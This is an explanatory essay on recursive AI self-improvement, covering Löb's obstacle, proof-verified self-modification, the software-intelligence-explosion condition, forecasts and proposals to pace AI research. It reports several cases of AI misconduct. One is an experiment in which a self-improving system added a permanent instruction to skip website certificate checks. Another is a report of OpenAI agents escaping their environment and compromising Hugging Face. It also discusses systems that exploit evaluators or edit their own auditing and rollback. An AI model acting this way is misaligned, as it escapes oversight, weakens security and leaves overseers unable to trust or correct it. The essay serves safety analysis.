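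The agent would have to prove each of the successor's actions safe in advance, which the first step rules out. Adding an axiom that everything the system proves is true, including what it proves using the new axiom, is worse because it makes the system inconsistent. The system could then prove that if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1 is true. By Löb's theorem, it could therefore prove 0 = 1, and from that it could prove anything, including that every action is safe.

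A designer can get around this obstacle by giving each successor a weaker proof system, since a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is sound. The designer can build a tower of systems, each with an axiom that the one below is sound, but every rewrite uses up a level. An agent that starts with 10,000 levels and rewrites itself 100 times a day will run out in 100 days.

Other remedies let the agent trust its successors more fully. An online post, *a simple model of the loebstacle*, explains that the strongest of these lead to contradictions and that weaker ones can lead to endless procrastination. For instance, an agent whose goal is to get a button pressed at some point might prove that its successor will make sure that happens, and so not press it. If each successor reasons the same way, none of them ever presses the button. Researchers have found partial solutions that take account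 of when each agent does its reasoning, but these also have limitations.

A third approach changes the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) presents two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle. Using them means abandoning the standard logics that underlie most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy.

An agent could also give up certainty. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* suggests it is plausible that a system of reasoned estimates, which new arguments can overturn, could trust itself without running into Löb's theorem. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. But small doubts add up over many rewrites. If each successor has an independent 99.9% chance of being trustworthy, the chance that 1,000 successive ones are all trustworthy is only about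 37%.

The obstacle may matter little for today's systems, which don't decide what to do by proving theorems. Fallenstein and Soares reviewed the work on it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with advanced AI. They write in their abstract (in MIRI's *New report*, 2015) that real agents are unlikely to act entirely on formal proofs. They studied proofs because these seemed to be the best available formal model of reasoning about a smarter successor.

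In a simpler arrangement, people decide to trust a proof checker such as Lean, and the AI system submits its proofs to the checker. The system doesn't have to prove that Lean is sound, just as mathematicians use arithmetic without first proving it consistent. But people have to justify that trust themselves, and justify it again if anyone changes the checker.

### What machine-written proofs can guarantee

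When Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine, long formal proofs took experts enormous effort. AI systems have since written such proofs for results as hard as those on Navier–Stokes and 3-SAT. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) argues that language models can now propose changes to a system along with proofs that the changes are acceptable. Only the small program that checks the proofs has to be trustworthy.

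Amin demonstrates this with an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, which users can modify while it runs. Every change needs a Lean proof that it extends the interpreter without altering what already worked. One change lets a number take the place of a function, so that (2 3 4) means 2 × 3 × 4, or 24. The system accepted it because ordinary sums such as (+ 1 2) still give 3. It rejected a change that would have doubled every numerical result. Users can also modify the rule for accepting changes, but that modification must pass a second check one level up.

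These proofs show that a change breaks nothing, but they don't show that it helps. For example, nobody proved that multiplying this way is useful. A rule that preserves all old results would also block a change that corrected a wrong result.

AI developers could use the same approach for some improvements. If a new routine provably gives the same output as the old one in half the time, a company can adopt it without testing the model's abilities again. But many faster routines don't give exactly the same output, because computers round their results. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A routine that saves time by adding numbers in a different order can therefore change the last digits. A designer can prove that the difference in one calculation stays small, but still has to test how it affects a model after months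 of training.

Other claims lack a formal statement to prove.

| Claim about a change | What a proof would need |
|---|---|
| The new routine gives the same output | The code of both routines |
| The agent cannot alter its evaluator | A complete description of its access to the computer |
| The new model helps users more | A definition of help and a description of what users will ask |
| The successor is wiser | A definition of wisdom |
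| The successor keeps its goals | A formal statement of those goals |

The last claim is easier for a Gödel machine to prove, because its utility function is a formula in its axioms. A language model's goals, as far as it has any, are spread through its weights, and nobody can yet translate them into such a formula.

Even a property that is easy to state gives no protection if nobody thinks to state it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on a system that rewrites both its agents and its own method of improvement. Researchers slipped in tasks that used homemade security certificates, and the system responded by adding a permanent instruction to skip checking whether a website is genuine. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further development on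 clean tasks. A rule against skipping the check would have been easy to write beforehand.

### Keeping the verifier fixed

How far can a system improve if its outside verifier stays the same? Lu (2026) examined this in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, using small programs that combine eight true-or-false inputs through seven logical operations. A repair agent had to choose the operations so that the program's outputs matched a required set. The verifier checked all 256 possible input combinations, so it never accepted a wrong repair.

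An agent that went through the candidates in a fixed order needed 1,094 checks on average, while one that used each failed check to rule out further candidates needed 10.4. Total computing fell by less than this factor of about 100, because the second agent had to filter the candidates itself. Only wider permissions made new problems solvable. Both agents could solve the same 2,187 problems, but when they were allowed to change only the four operations nearest the inputs, they could solve just 81, however well they searched.

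Lu's verifier tried every case, which quickly becomes infeasible as the number of inputs grows. A program with 64 binary inputs has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ cases, and checking a billion of them a second would take almost 600 years. For some kinds of program, a proof based on the program's structure can avoid checking every case, but a correct program isn't guaranteed to have a short proof.

A verifier that is always right about answers still doesn't show which successor is better. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes an agent that rewrites its own tools and working methods while Lean stays fixed. The agent developed tools to catch references to nonexistent theorems and to repair failed proofs. Its results improved substantially but remained well below those of the best human-designed systems. Lean can certify each proof the agent writes,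 but a benchmark is needed to measure whether a new version proves more theorems than the old one. Lu likewise treats choosing a successor as a separate problem that needs fresh tests and a statistical guarantee.

Lu also proves a limit that doesn't depend on computing power. Suppose a person wants either 0 or 1 as the answer, and nothing the system can observe indicates which. A verifier that must be right in both cases can't accept either answer, so the system has to find out what the person wants or decline to answer. It needs to learn this preference only once, from the person or from a written record, but getting better at proving theorems can't replace that information.

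## What follows for the pace of AI progress and its dangers?

Most of the limits on testing apply to human researchers too. A human team also has to wait for an experiment to finish, needs about 6,200 tasks to confirm a one-point gain, and can miss a fault that takes six months to appear. These limits shrink an AI system's lead over people without reversing it.

In the 100-hour research cycle, an AI that did the 50 hours of mental work 50 times faster needed 51 hours. If the experiment took 500 hours instead of 50, people would need 550 hours and the AI 501. The AI would still be about 10% faster, so the relative claim would hold. But it would complete only about 17 cycles a year instead of 172, which matters a great deal for a runaway process. The relative claim could fail if the AI made worse use of its tests than people do, for example by exploiting flaws in the evaluator more often.

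### When does progress accelerate?

The absolute claim depends on whether each improvement brings the next one sooner. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a condition for this in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They imagine AI systems do all the research and hardware stays fixed. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but each further improvement takes more work to find. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort (all the research done so far) doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1.

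Eth and Davidson illustrate this with AI researchers who each write one paper a month. After enough papers, efficiency doubles and the same chips can run twice as many researchers.

| Doubling | Researchers | Papers needed, slowing case | Months | Papers needed, accelerating case | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

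In the slowing case, each doubling requires three times as many papers as the one before, but there are only twice as many researchers to write them. In the accelerating case, each doubling requires only one and a half times as many papers, so it takes three quarters as long as the one before. All the doublings together would then take 8 months, at which point progress in the model becomes infinite, though physical limits would end the process before then.

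Each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. The value of *r* is 0.63 in the slowing case and 1.71 in the accelerating case.

Progress continues even if *r* is below 1. If *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software becomes about 30 times as efficient in roughly a year. AI systems could therefore become far more capable even if the absolute claim is false.

### Is the condition met?

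Researchers can estimate *r* before AI takes over the work by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. For computer algorithms in general, the median improvement was 28% a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. That gives an *r* of 4, though Eth and Davidson warn that it rests on questionable assumptions. Data from image recognition is more relevant and gives a median estimate of 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates in other fields run from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems like 3-SAT.

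Most of these figures measure only efficiency. After allowing for new abilities and better scaffolds, Eth and Davidson put *r* at about 1 to 4. They then lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers' hardware grew throughout the period and may have caused some of the progress. The final range includes 1, so it doesn't settle whether progress would accelerate.

The correction for hardware could also be too small. Suppose compute has a weight of two thirds in research, labour has the other third, and ρ is 0. If compute grew as fast as the number of researchers, holding compute fixed would cut *r* to a third of its measured value, and the estimate for image recognition would fall from 1.4 to 0.47.

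Counting researchers is a crude way to measure effort because it's unclear whose work to count. Language models use ideas that came from image recognition, and companies use ideas from universities. Epoch AI adds that most software progress may have come from better data. Much of the rest may have come from a few changes that help more at larger scale, and a company with fixed hardware could not keep scaling up to benefit from them. But Epoch AI also thinks that some earlier analyses used overly conservative estimates, so the errors could go either way.

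Eth and Davidson also make two optimistic assumptions about testing. They think AI researchers might learn what they need from small experiments, and note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. They also think training runs could keep getting shorter. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, a developer could cut the run to a third of its length and still use ten times as much effective compute. Neither assumption helps when a test takes a long time because a fault is slow to appear or a person must read the results.

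### How much progress could fit into a year?

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, turns these estimates into a forecast. It starts from the point where a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, and it holds compute for experiments constant. Davidson and Houlden ran many simulations, varying the inputs they were unsure of. In these simulations, software progress immediately became 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8, and *r* started between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.

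In about 60% of the simulations, AI made more than three years of progress in one year, and in about 20% it made more than ten. A year of progress means the amount made in a year at recent rates. Davidson and Houlden assume that half of this came from software and half from more compute. Since only software improves in the simulations, three years of progress requires six years' worth of software progress.

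These percentages are not the probability of a runaway process, because a large first jump in speed could be enough without further acceleration. If software progress became eight times as fast and stayed there, a year would bring four years of overall progress. Ten years of progress in one would take a twentyfold jump, which is also within the forecast's range. At the median *r* of 1.2, each doubling of software efficiency initially raises the pace by only about 3.5%, so the forecast depends heavily on the size of the first jump.

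The estimates of that jump come from surveys of AI researchers and from a simple model, which gives a factor of 15. The model assumes that ρ is 0, so compute never caps research. With a ρ of −0.4, it gives a factor of 4.3, which would bring only about two years of progress in a year.

The median *r* also depends on several guesses. Davidson and Houlden started from the 1.4 for image recognition, raised it to about 4 to account for new abilities and better use of trained models, and then lowered it in steps to 1.2. A modest change to one of those steps could put it below 1. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the exact numbers.

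The forecast also assumes that nobody pauses to understand what the AI has done, check that it is safe or assess legal risks. Such pauses would slow progress considerably. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software has recently doubled about every three months, so at eight times that pace it would double every 11 days. If the company spent 30 days testing each doubling before using it for research, a doubling would take 41 days. Progress would then be only 2.2 times as fast as before, and each doubling would take at least 30 days whatever the value of *r*.

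By late 2026, some forecasters expected AI research to be automated very soon. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by forecasting that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. At that point, a company would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human team without AI. In August, the most bullish of these forecasters had put the chance of reaching that point before 2029 at only 50%.

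The same group had earlier found progress slower than it expected. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared events with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research takes off during 2027. Progress on measurable predictions was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they revised to about 75% in July. METR's estimate changed their view, but it doesn't show whether *r* is above 1, because AI could double the pace of research once without making it accelerate further.

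Other forecasts vary widely. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Many others remain sceptical. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* argues that the year's evidence is less decisive than it first looks, partly because models still struggle with complex real-world tasks.

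### Who gains from skipping tests?

Slow progress isn't necessarily safe. The difficulty of testing slows down only developers that insist on reliable tests. Suppose each new model takes 90 days to build and another 90 to test thoroughly. A careful developer produces two generations a year, while one that skips the tests produces four. Suppose also that 5% of candidates have acquired a harmful goal and that thorough testing catches 90% of them. Over a year, the careless developer has a 19% chance of adopting at least one harmful candidate, compared with about 1% for the careful developer.

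Some of the careless developer's mistakes would set it back against its competitors. If a new model is worse at research, the developer loses time and has a reason to find the fault. But a model with a changed goal may be just as good at research, so the developer could keep its lead without noticing anything wrong.

An AI system that designs its own successor faces the same choice. If it is trying to preserve its goals in the successor, it has a reason to test carefully, but it may then fall behind a system that tests less carefully.

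Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that AI companies increasingly see a need to slow down, but none can do so alone without falling behind. Skipping tests can help a company get ahead of rivals that test thoroughly and keep up with rivals that skip them, so all the companies may end up skipping tests even if each would prefer that everyone ran them.

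Companies sometimes slow down unilaterally. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its work on new models, but only after its agents had escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki then wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

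### Scoring ability and neglecting safety

A fast search improves what its evaluator measures. A computer can quickly count how many programs a model writes correctly, but it's much harder to measure whether the model would behave well with more power or less supervision. If ability and safety are unrelated among the candidates, picking the most able one doesn't improve safety on average. If their correlation is −0.2, the most able of 1,000 candidates will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average in ability and 0.6 below average in safety.

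Nobody knows the real correlation, and it could be positive. But Pu and colleagues cite evidence that even harmless-looking further training can weaken a model's safety. They also found that researchers studying systems that revise their own method of improvement examined gains in ability more than whether safety rules survived or people could still intervene. A search can improve safety when someone supplies good measures of it, as happened when agents reduced ten faults in small models.

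### When people become the slowest stage

Human review takes up a larger share of the research cycle as the other stages get faster. In the original 100-hour cycle, people spend 10 hours judging the result, so skipping this stage would save only a tenth of the time. Suppose an AI does the thinking and coding 50 times faster, and better methods cut the experiment from 50 hours to 5. The cycle then takes 15.8 hours, and human judging accounts for 63% of it. If the AI also judged the results 50 times faster, the cycle would take 6 hours. A company that previously had little reason to remove human review could now work 2.6 times as fast by doing so.

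The company could instead have people check a random tenth of the changes. This would catch most faults that appear in many changes, but it would miss a single harmful change nine times out of ten. People could also focus on the changes an AI monitor flags, though the monitor may miss the same faults as the system it checks. According to Pu and colleagues, a system that can edit its own auditing or rollback procedures could weaken human oversight further.

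### Proposals to buy time

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier." They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research, in wording that Fortune (2026) called careful and slightly vague. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they wanted governments to have the option of slowing down later, because no company or country could do it alone, but they did not call for a stop or a pause. The letter alone would not give anyone more time for testing.

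Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside AI companies, and would set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. According to the details quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), a company that developed a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially.

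Such a wait would leave time for large tests, but not for finding a fault that takes six months to appear. It would delay AI progress by less than its length suggests, because the company could keep using its older models. If a new model would make research 20% faster, a company that went without it for 75 days would lose only about 12 days of progress. Lifland's model predicts that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher by about two months, and of AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These medians are uncertain and assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. A rule that covered only large improvements might delay progress less, since a company could release many small ones.

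Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter version, with a 14-day wait. It has also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait would delay the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout, and that the training delay would add only two or three days.

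Some critics think these measures are far too weak. Lifland supports the waiting period but argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international agreement that includes China. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei's offer amounts to slowing to 85 when the driver needs to stop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" and objects that the company is still racing towards superintelligence.

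Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. In June, Anthropic had supported a pause, but only if several leading companies in several countries stopped under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026).

Others oppose slowing down at all or doubt the motives behind the proposals. House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium in September, citing competition with China, and said that AI companies were responsible for making their products safe. According to *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, told the companies to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission to slow down. Sacks did not address the companies' main problem, which is that a rival may not slow down with them. Scientific American noted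 that Anthropic called for a pause days after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public, and that sceptics see such warnings as a business strategy. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that Amodei's latest proposals had been poorly received outside Anthropic.

The objection about China depends on how long the American lead is. Lifland's figures suggest that the waiting period alone would not erase a lead of more than a few months. A pause of several years could erase it, so Lifland wants an agreement with China first and would resume development if China refused.

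Critics also worry about which companies the rules would cover. In October, Sacks objected to a draft bill by Anthropic that would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his warning that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage startups. A fixed threshold does cover more companies as compute gets cheaper, but it can also miss dangerous models as software improves. If training efficiency doubles every six months, as Eth and Davidson estimate, then after two years a developer can match a model at the threshold with a sixteenth of the compute. Eth and Davidson suggest monitoring the pace of software progress directly and requiring extra precautions before a company develops systems that would push progress past a set limit, such as five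 times the recent rate.
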